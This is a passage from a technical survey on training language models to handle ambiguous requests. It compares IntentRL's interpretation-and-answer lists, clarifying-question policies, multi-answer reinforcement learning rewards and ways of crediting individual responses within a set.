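The training data pair each question with all its correct answers. Nobody has to write out the interpretations, which makes the data cheaper to collect. The different answers can come, for example, from annotators who understood the question differently.

The model first reasons about the question in writing and then lists its interpretations and answers. A program pairs the listed answers with the correct ones so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It can use each answer in only one pair. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For answers in words, it is a measure of word overlap between 0 and 1. If M is the total similarity of the best pairing, the reward is

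$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{M}{\text{number of correct answers}} & \text{if the question has several correct answers (recall)}\\[2ex]\dfrac{M}{\text{number of answers listed}} & \text{if it has only one (precision)}\end{cases}$$

In another example, a passage describes the history of Silesia, and a user who has just asked about Bohemia's rule asks "What other state ruled it?" The annotators list Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire as correct answers. IntentRL gave these three plus the Piast duchy and the Austrian Habsburg Monarchy, so its recall is 3/3 and its precision is 3/5. The question is ambiguous, so only recall counts and the response gets the full reward. The two extra answers are defensible, because the passage mentions both as later stages of Silesia's history. Low precision can therefore mean that the annotators' list is incomplete.

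The recall reward is close to intent recall, the fraction of intents that a list of search results covers. The pairing rule avoids the problem that thin overviews cause for α-nDCG. In the Mercury example, the brief overview E could earn credit for only one of the three correct answers, because it could be paired with only one. Response B, the near copy of A, would earn nothing extra.

Training uses a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Community Alignment researchers also used, with 16 responses to each question.

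### Why the mix of examples matters

Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, has 741 ambiguous training questions and 5,727 clear ones. Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous ones until they outnumber the clear ones by three to one.

The proportion of ambiguous questions affects whether listing two answers earns more reward than giving one. Suppose the model can't tell whether a question has one correct answer or two, and the chance of two is q. Giving one correct answer earns 1 if the question is clear and 1/2 if it is ambiguous. Adding the second answer earns 1/2 if the question is clear and 1 if it is ambiguous, so it has the higher expected reward when q is above 1/2. Before the model takes the wording into account, q is 75% with the three-to-one mix, which favours listing both answers, and only 11% with the original data, which favours giving one.

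The results fit this explanation. When Saparina and Lapata trained on the original mix, the share of ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions for which the model gave every correct answer fell from 61.0% to 15.5%, while precision on clear questions rose from 40.7% to 82.1%. The mix therefore works much like λ in maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which sets how much relevance to give up for variety. But a developer has to choose the mix before training, whereas a search engine can change λ for each query.

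### Results on ambiguous questions

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, separately on Abg-CoQA and on Ambrosia, a dataset of database requests. They then tested the Ambrosia-trained model on AmbiQT, which has more complex, real-world databases that weren't in its training data. The table compares IntentRL with prompts that ask for interpretations and with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. The first number in each cell is recall, and the second is *full coverage*, the share of questions for which the response contains every correct answer.

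| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 62.3% / 45.5% | 22.5% / 3.8% | 20.5% / 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 63.1% / 45.5% | 46.2% / 18.3% | 60.5% / 38.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 48.1% / 20.3% | 68.5% / 58.8% | 32.9% / 9.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 78.1% / 61.0% | 82.4% / 74.1% | 66.9% / 49.1% |

IntentRL beat a model almost 60 times its size on all three datasets. Supervised fine-tuning did well on Ambrosia but poorly on AmbiQT, probably because the model had learned patterns specific to Ambrosia's databases. On Ambrosia, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached only 16.0% full coverage with the same prompt. That version dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

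These questions all come with a passage or a database, which limits the possible interpretations. On AmbigQA, a set of general knowledge questions without accompanying text, IntentRL scored only 13.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while the untrained model scored 6.3. A small model often doesn't know the facts, even when it identifies the right interpretation. About 7% of the AmbigQA questions also have more than five interpretations, and one has 41.

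### Readings that nobody needed

The table below shows results for clear questions, where one answer is enough.

| Method | Abg-CoQA, recall | Abg-CoQA, precision | Ambrosia, recall | Ambrosia, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 77.7% | 40.6% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.6% | 70.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL | 90.9% | 40.7% | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL, original mix | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.5% | 81.7% |

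On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL often lists extra interpretations for questions that have only one. Its precision of 40.7% is almost the same as the untrained model's, although the reward for clear questions was meant to discourage extra answers. The model may instead have raised its reward by matching the annotators' wording more closely. Its word overlap with the correct answers to clear questions rose from 59.2% to 84.4%.

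The extra answers do have some value, because each one gives the model another chance to be right. IntentRL's recall on clear questions is 90.9%, compared with 82.1% for the version trained on the original mix. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing too many plausible readings is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. This is reasonable if readers can tell which answer applies, but if they can't, an unneeded second answer can make them doubt a correct first one.

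Labels help only if they describe their answers accurately. In a check of 172 pairs from 60 ambiguous questions, people judged that the interpretation fitted the answer in 90.0% of cases on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on Ambrosia. But labels can fail, as they did for the film request. Two of IntentRL's five queries apply the budget to both genres, two apply it only to thrillers, and the fifth looks for entries that list two genres at once, which don't exist in that database. None of the five descriptions states that the budget applies only to thrillers, so a user who meant that would have to read the SQL. The reward can't detect this because it compares only the answers. A program could at least run the queries and merge those that return the same films.

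### Compared with independent samples

Saparina and Lapata also tested whether sampling several responses independently would find the same answers. They gave the untrained Qwen3 4B an ordinary prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. On Abg-CoQA, recall was 35.0% with one response, 41.9% with five and 43.8% with ten. On Ambrosia, ten responses didn't cover all the correct answers for any of the 131 ambiguous questions.

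Prompting the same model for a list of answers raised recall to 58.5% on Abg-CoQA. On Ambrosia, it reached only 23.8%, slightly less than the 24.2% from ten independent samples, so IntentRL's advantage there came mainly from training rather than the list format. A version of IntentRL that listed answers without interpretations had about the same recall as the full version on both datasets, so writing out the interpretations seems to help readers more than it improves recall.

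These tests used one small model at a temperature of 0.7. They don't rule out better results from methods designed for variety, such as Intent Factored Generation.

### Coverage without intent shares

Search systems have the same trade-off between recall and precision. A longer list covers more intents but contains more results that a given user doesn't want. IntentRL's reward penalises surplus answers only on clear questions. When a question is ambiguous, a surplus answer's only drawback is that it takes up one of the five places.

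The reward doesn't depend on intent shares. For "Tell me about Mercury", a list with A and C (the planet and the metal) and a list with C and D (the metal and the god) both have a recall of 2/3, although the first satisfies 69% of users and the second 40%. A developer who knew the shares could weight each correct answer by its share, which would give the two lists 0.8 and 0.5. The order of the answers doesn't affect the reward either, so a model could put the planet last even though half the users want it.

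Weighting every reading equally matters less when there is room to show them all. The ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia have between two and three correct answers on average. How common each reading is would matter more for requests with many readings, or on a small screen with room for only two.

### Qulac and questions to the user

A system can ask the user which reading they meant instead of listing the readings. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) studies this in search with Qulac, a dataset built from 198 TREC Web Track queries. It treats each of the queries' 762 intents as a different user. Online workers and two expert annotators wrote 2,639 clarifying questions, such as "Do you want a biography?" for the query "euclid". Workers then answered the questions as if they had one particular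 intent.

The search system adds the words of the question and the answer to the original query and searches again. The share of searches with a relevant first result rose from 19% to 50% with the best available question. This is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best question after seeing its effect. In the main comparison, a trained selection method raised the share from 18% to 27%, while the worst questions lowered it to 15%.

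Questions helped more with ambiguous queries than with faceted ones. The best question raised the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant result (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on) by 0.39 for ambiguous queries and 0.29 for faceted ones. Learning that someone wants the metal rules out everything about the planet, but a user interested in one facet may want others too.

The trained method improved results for 45% of the intents and worsened them for 19%. In one case, a user typed "dog heat" and the system asked about caring for a dog during heat. The user replied that they wanted to know what happens when a dog is too hot, and the results became much worse because the search system matched words and couldn't use the explanation. A current language model would probably understand the reply, but the user would still need an extra turn to answer the question.

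### Training models to decide when to ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* found that models become even less likely to ask for clarification when they have retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual training data discourage clarifying questions. People who compare responses see only the next turn, so a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question whose benefit would come later.

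Their method therefore simulates the rest of the conversation. For each candidate question, simulated users with different intents reply, and the model answers each of them. Training favours the response that gives the most users the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, it favours the direct answer.

With Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, a model that always answered directly had an F1 of 24.8, and one that always asked a clarifying question first had 36.5. A combined model, which chose between the two, asked in 57% of cases and scored 29.1. Using the always-asking model for a random 57% of questions and the direct one for the rest would score higher, at about 31.5. A comparison with another base model suggests that the combined model's decisions about when to ask were slightly better than chance. It was probably worse than the always-asking model at writing clarifying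 questions.

The simulated users may also have been unusually helpful. GPT-4 played them with access to the expected answer, and the researchers removed replies only if they contained that answer outright. Asking for clarification raised scores even on unambiguous questions, perhaps partly because the replies contained hints.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, add the option of listing several answers. Their reward is

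$$\text{accuracy}-\alpha\times(\text{questions asked})-\beta\times(\text{words in the answer})$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and this α is unrelated to the one in α-nDCG. A question is worth asking if it would raise expected accuracy by more than α points, and a list that adds m words is worth writing if it would raise expected accuracy by more than βm points. The prompt includes α and β, so a developer can set different values for a phone and a desktop computer without retraining the model.

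The table shows how three models responded to higher penalties on AmbigQA. The first column shows how often each model asked a question as α rose from 0 to 20, and the second shows how often it gave several answers as β rose from 0.1 to 5.

| Model | Asked a question | Gave several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on this reward | 55% → 18% | 29% → 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% → 50% | 24% → 25% |
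| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% → 22% | 67% → 58% |

Only the trained model adapted strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions when asking was penalized more heavily. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model was also more accurate (65.7) than an untrained model that always asked (62.7), always listed answers (54.6) or always guessed (52.3).

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a small separate component to decide whether to ask or answer, and leaves the language model unchanged. In a task where the model has to identify which object a user means, such as one of several jackets, the component learns to ask only when the user's reply would rule out some of the remaining candidates.

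### The comparison with ACT

Saparina and Lapata compare IntentRL with ACT, a method that *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced to teach models when to ask clarifying questions. ACT trains a model on pairs of responses, one that asks and one that answers, and uses simulated conversations to check whether a question leads to the right answer. On Abg-CoQA, the embedding similarity between the final answers and the correct ones was 83.0 for IntentRL and 75.1 for ACT.

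This difference is weak evidence that listing is better than asking. The two methods used different base models, and ACT trained on only 250 conversations, while IntentRL used the whole training set. Gemini Ultra scored 77.5 in Chen and colleagues' test with ten example conversations in its prompt and no further training, so part of the gap may reflect the base models. A list of answers also has several chances to resemble a correct one, and the score doesn't account for the effort of reading the list.

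ACT had also barely learned when to ask on this dataset. About 88% of the test questions are clear, so a model that never asked would make the right choice more often than ACT, which did so 86.2% of the time.

In another experiment, Saparina and Lapata keep the base model the same. IntentRL first lists the interpretations, then uses them to write an open-ended clarifying question. A larger model simulates users with different intents, and IntentRL answers each one. The table shows recall and full coverage on ambiguous questions.

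| Approach | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| IntentRL's list | 78.1% / 61.0% | 82.4% / 74.1% |
| Clarifying question based on IntentRL's list | 73.1% / 55.3% | 76.2% / 63.4% |
| Clarifying question by untrained Qwen3 4B, no list | 57.3% / 36.6% | 36.3% / 8.4% |

Some questions were about the wrong thing, and the simulated users sometimes left out a possible reply. The model also sometimes gave the same answer to users who wanted different ones. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise identifies answering after the clarification as the main bottleneck. The comparison still favours the list, because training rewarded IntentRL for listing and not for asking. But it shows that a model needs to find the possible readings before it can ask a useful question. Neither experiment involved real users choosing between a list and a question.

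### When a list, a set or a question costs least

The cheapest option may be none of the three. A system can guess and let the user correct it. Suppose the most common intent has share p, answering a clarifying question costs the user c, and a wrong guess costs w before the user corrects it, which costs another c. Guessing then costs (1 − p)(w + c) on average, while asking costs everyone c. Asking is cheaper when

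$$p<\frac{w}{w+c}$$

*Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) puts the effort of answering a clarifying question at 8.3 and of inspecting a document at 17.0. With these figures, a search engine should ask unless more than about two thirds of users share one intent. For "Tell me about Mercury", half the users want the planet, so it should ask. But someone who wanted the metal can see from the first sentence that a response is about the planet. If noticing this takes an effort of only 2, the threshold falls to 19%, and guessing takes less effort than asking.

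The film request is different because users may not notice the mistake. The cost w then includes whatever they do with the wrong list of films, so asking or listing is better even if one reading is much more common. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, account for these stakes by weighing the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a question in a medical diagnosis but not in a casual game. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, similarly conclude that how much feedback a search system should request depends on how much the feedback improves the query and how much effort it takes to give.

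A list takes less of the user's time than a question when the answers are short and the user can skip to the right one. On a screen, someone asking about Mercury can glance at three labels and read one answer. A voice assistant has to read the list aloud. If it starts with the planet and users stop listening after their own answer, they hear 0.7 unwanted answers on average (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2). At 150 words a minute, that wastes less than six seconds if each answer is 20 words long, but almost a minute if each is 200. If a question and its reply take ten seconds, asking is quicker once the answers are longer than about 36 words.

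A list also suits people who can recognise what they meant but would struggle to explain it. The Silesia user may not know enough history to reply "the state that ruled it in the 14th century". A multiple-choice question solves this problem without making the user read every answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) reports a user study in which people helped a system identify the program they wanted. They answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions that required them to supply a program's output. Saparina and Lapata suggest offering the interpretations as options and letting users reply in their own words if none fits.

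A set of full responses takes the most reading, so it is hard to justify when short labels can separate the meanings. It is more useful when people have to see a response to know whether they like it, as with a wedding speech or a message of comfort. It also suits someone who wants variety, such as a writer collecting story ideas, because asking them to choose one result in advance would take that variety away.

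## Multi-answer reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole set

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each response on its own, which pushes a model towards its most likely answer. Suppose each training request about Mercury comes from a user with one meaning in mind, and a response earns 1 if it addresses that meaning and 0 otherwise. Always giving the most popular answer earns more on average (0.50) than giving each answer in proportion to the share of users who want it (0.38), as with the opinions on car-free streets. Training therefore favours a model that always writes about the planet, although half the users want something else.

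A correct answer can also fade when it is just as good as the others. For a simplified model, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, give the effect of one training step on the log-probability of response y as

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)=\eta\,\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

Here η is the size of the step, and A(y), the *advantage*, is the response's reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the push on the first is three times as strong. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a feedback loop in which common answers become even more common. Li, Xu and colleagues also warn, in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, that when training software rescales rewards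 within a group of responses, a few early successes can drown out other correct answers.

### Rewarding a list of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a list instead. Their model reasons once and then gives K different answers, a₁ to a_K. If Y* is the set of correct answers, the reward is the number of correct answers in the list:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in Y^*]$$

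A list that contains the same answer twice earns nothing. With K = 1, this is the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

When a question has only one correct answer, the reward is 1 if the list of K answers contains it and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then *pass@K*, the chance of solving a problem within K attempts. This is the same measure as Chen and Karger's 1-call at n. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses pass@K to measure "coverage", by which it means solving problems rather than serving users with different intents. When a question has several correct answers, the reward is the number of them that the list contains.

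In every case, the expected reward is the sum of each answer's chance of being correct, so the best list contains the K different answers that are individually most likely to be correct. This is the probability ranking principle with exact repeats removed.

### Results on three tasks

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, a medical dataset, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history and suggests diagnoses, several of which can be correct. For HotpotQA, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer a question, so the model had to guess among plausible answers, only one of which was correct. In MBPP, the model writes short programs that could each be written in several ways.

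Each cell of the table gives the reported share of correct answers, the accuracy of a single answer (*top-1 accuracy*) and the number of tokens used for all three answers. For code, the share is the average number of correct programs divided by three.

| Method | Diagnosis | Incomplete questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single answers, sampled three times | 0.62 / 0.50 / 1,191 | 0.17 / 0.19 / 1,466 | 0.33 / 0.29 / 512 |
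| Trained on single answers, prompted for a list | 0.67 / 0.42 / 695 | 0.23 / 0.17 / 551 | 0.32 / 0.35 / 695 |
| No extra training, prompted for a list | 0.31 / 0.24 / 1,131 | 0.20 / 0.17 / 1,265 | 0.30 / 0.34 / 665 |
| Multi-answer training | 0.79 / 0.42 / 677 | 0.27 / 0.19 / 544 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 235 |

On diagnosis, multi-answer training raised the share of correct answers from 62% to 79%, but top-1 accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. Prompting the single-answer model for a list lowered top-1 accuracy by the same amount, so the loss may come from the list format rather than the new reward. The two measures also seem to define a correct answer differently. If they used the same definition, and the first of the three diagnoses were correct 42% of the time, the other two would have to be correct more than 97% of the time to bring the average to 79%. Top-1 accuracy may compare the first answer with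 a single preferred diagnosis.

The gain on incomplete questions is harder to judge. Puri and colleagues report a chance below 30% that at least one of the three answers is correct, so 0.27 is probably that chance and not the share of correct answers. The 0.17 for independent samples can't be the same quantity, because it is lower than the accuracy of a single sample. It is safer to compare the two models that list three answers, where the gain is from 0.23 to 0.27.

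On code, multi-answer training improved all three figures, and the trained model used less than half as many tokens as independent sampling. On the other two tasks, the single-answer model used almost as few tokens as the multi-answer model when prompted for a list, so most of the reduction comes from reasoning once before writing a list.

When each model gave 30 answers per patient, the multi-answer model suggested about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer model about four. As the list length K rose from two to five, the average number of correct diagnoses rose from 1.6 to 3.1, but the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 78% to 62%. In this test, the share at K = 3 was 68%, well below the 79% in the main comparison.

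### Confidence for each answer

In a second version, the model also states a confidence qᵢ for each answer. Training subtracts a penalty called the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the confidences and the outcomes:

$$R'=R-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(q_i-\mathbf{1}[a_i\in Y^*]\bigr)^2$$

If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q, the expected squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest at q = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. It can't gain by listing answers that are certain to be wrong and giving them zero confidence, because losing a possible correct answer lowers the reward more than the smaller penalty raises it.

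On diagnosis, this version reduced the average gap between the model's confidence in its first answer and that answer's accuracy from 0.16 to 0.01, while the share of correct answers stayed almost the same (0.77). On code, the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.37. On incomplete questions, it was still 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a single-answer model trained with a Brier penalty. The multi-answer model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although its list usually didn't contain the correct answer.

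This training could also teach a model intent shares. If each training example came from one user, and only the meaning that user intended counted as correct, the chance that "planet" is correct would equal its intent share. The model would then learn to list the K most common meanings with a share for each. DDXPlus instead gives a list of acceptable diagnoses, so the confidence only expresses how likely a diagnosis is to be on that list.

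### What the reward leaves out

With such lists, every correct answer counts as 1, however common or important it is. In one example from Puri and colleagues, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The nine correct answers include pneumonia, tuberculosis, a possible heart attack and acid reflux. The trained model answered pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis, which scores 2 because pulmonary embolism is not on the list. Acid reflux, bronchitis and stable angina would have scored 3. Weighting each diagnosis by its probability or danger could give the model's answers the higher score.

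The uniqueness check misses duplicate answers that are worded differently. The diagnoses shown for another patient include both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same condition. For code, Puri and colleagues count programs as different if their grammatical structure differs. The trained model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and only the second uses a different method.

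The problem is worse for longer responses, which can repeat one another in different words. If a judge marked each Mercury response separately, the reward would favour {A, B, E}, which contains two accounts of the planet, over {A, C, D}, even though {A, B, E} satisfies fewer users. IntentRL, which lists interpretations with their answers, avoids this through its pairing rule.

### A reward function for each kind of user

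GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward function with several, each with its own probability. One function might favour short answers and another long ones, so each can stand for one kind of user. The model writes n responses independently, and training credits the set with its best response under each function. If function R_c has probability p_c, a set S scores

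$$\sum_c p_c\,\max_{y\in S}R_c(y)$$

The at-least-one objective, which IA-Select uses to choose search results, is

$$\sum_c p_c\Bigl(1-\prod_{y\in S}\bigl(1-V(y\mid c)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where V(y | c) is the chance that response y satisfies a user with intent c. If every response satisfies either everyone with an intent or nobody, the two formulas are identical. Each then adds up the shares of the intents that at least one response serves.

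The search formula and the maximum differ when a response satisfies only some of the users with an intent. Two responses that each have a 50% chance of satisfying a user score 75% under the search formula, which treats the chances as independent. They score 50% under the maximum, which in effect assumes that both responses satisfy the same people. For {A, B, E}, the search formula gives 69.7% and the maximum 65%, while the true figure is 67% if B only repeats A. The maximum is the more cautious choice for samples from one model, which tend to fail the same users.

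A larger difference is that IA-Select chooses a set, while GX-Chen and colleagues train a model that draws its responses independently. If the model serves intent c with probability π_c, and each such response satisfies everyone with that intent, the share of users that n draws satisfy is

$$\sum_c p_c\bigl(1-(1-\pi_c)^n\bigr)$$

For n of at least 2, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best probabilities. If the k most common intents get a positive probability, each of them gets

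$$\pi_c=1-\frac{(k-1)\,p_c^{-1/(n-1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j^{-1/(n-1)}}$$

The table applies these formulas to the Mercury shares. The last column shows what a system could achieve by choosing the meanings directly.

| Responses | Planet | Metal | God | Users satisfied, independent draws | Users satisfied, chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 35% | 3% | 61% | 80% |
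| 3 | 48% | 33% | 18% | 73% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 98% | 100% |

The more responses a user sees, the more often the model should write about the rarer meanings. But with three independent draws, even the best probabilities satisfy only 73% of users, barely more than the model would satisfy by writing about each meaning in proportion to its intent share. More training can't raise that limit, because independent draws sometimes repeat a meaning. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that writing the answers one after another can avoid repeats, but point out that independent draws need no special format and make it easier to credit each response.

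In one test, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted only correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new objective produced answers in all four ranges without lowering overall accuracy. With a single reward function, the model could have reached the maximum reward without this variety, because always giving the same correct answer to a problem already earns a perfect pass@K.

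*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar objective with the list format. It scores each answer on several criteria and credits the list with its best answer under randomly drawn weights. On questions that need several paragraphs, the best of 30 answers scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.63 for Puri and colleagues' reward. Training single responses for their best-of-k score reached 0.80, so most of that improvement didn't depend on varied weights. The method also didn't beat single-reward training on chatbot responses whose five quality scores closely matched. To serve different users, a developer would need reward functions that capture how those users actually disagree, and creating them is as hard as listing the users' intents.

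### Crediting single responses for a set's success

Another difficulty with training on sets is that a set's score doesn't show how much each response contributed. Suppose a model draws responses A, B and C, which together satisfy 69% of users, and B satisfies exactly the same users as A. The table shows five ways to assign credit to the three responses.

| Credit for each response | A: planet | B: copy of A | C: metal |
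|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the whole set | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Its score on its own | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Loss if the set lacked it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average score of the pairs that contain it | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Shapley value | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.24 |

A response's *Shapley value* is what it adds on average over all the orders in which the responses could join the set. A adds 0.45 when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after, so A and B split the credit for the planet.

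Scoring each response on its own again produces a model that always writes about the planet. The first and third rules avoid this problem. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on a response leaves its average update unchanged. These two rules therefore train towards the same objective on average, but sharing the whole score usually makes the updates noisier. Puri and colleagues give the whole list a single reward, so within it a reworded answer gets as much credit as a new one.

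*Set reinforcement learning*, the framework behind *Poly-EPO*, uses the fourth rule. Orney and colleagues draw N responses, form sets of n from them and score every set. A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. In the example, the average over the three pairs is 0.61, so training would make C more likely and A and B slightly less likely. *SPIRAL* (2026) assigns the same kind of credit. Both papers reject the third rule so that all members of a set share its reward.

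For pass@n, Orney and colleagues calculate that a correct response has an advantage of (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that any one response is correct. With n = 4, the advantage falls from 0.41 at p = 0.2 to 0.0016 at p = 0.8. Another correct response adds little when the set probably contains one already, much as IA-Select gives little weight to an intent that earlier results already cover.

Orney and colleagues' objective multiplies a set's average reward by the number of different strategies in the set, divided by n. A language model judges which responses use the same strategy. On mathematics tests, training with this objective raised pass@k by up to 20% over ordinary training. On two simpler tasks with endless possible solutions, the trained model found more than five times as many successful strategies.

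However, the product can favour wrong answers. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the set has three places. Three copies of the correct answer score 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, while two copies and a wrong answer score 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. Rewarding the wrong answer may help a model explore during training, but a user who sees the set gains nothing from it. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same objection to diversity bonuses in general, and their objective avoids the problem because a response that no reward function favours adds nothing.

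The Shapley value did well in a test on advertising. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, trained a model to write five search queries for each request, whose combined results competed in an ad auction. They retrieved the results for each query once and reused them to score all 31 combinations of queries. In simulated auctions, the starting model's sets had an average value of 60.3. Training with Shapley credit raised this to 66.7. Scoring each query on its own lowered it to 55.0, and sharing the whole reward lowered it to 43.3. Sharing should work on average, so its poor result may reflect noise or errors in the program that scored the sets during training.

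Scoring many combinations could take little compute for text responses too. If a judge rates eight responses for three intents, those 24 ratings are enough to score all 56 sets of three, by taking the highest rating in the set for each intent. However, an error in one rating can affect all 21 sets that contain that response.
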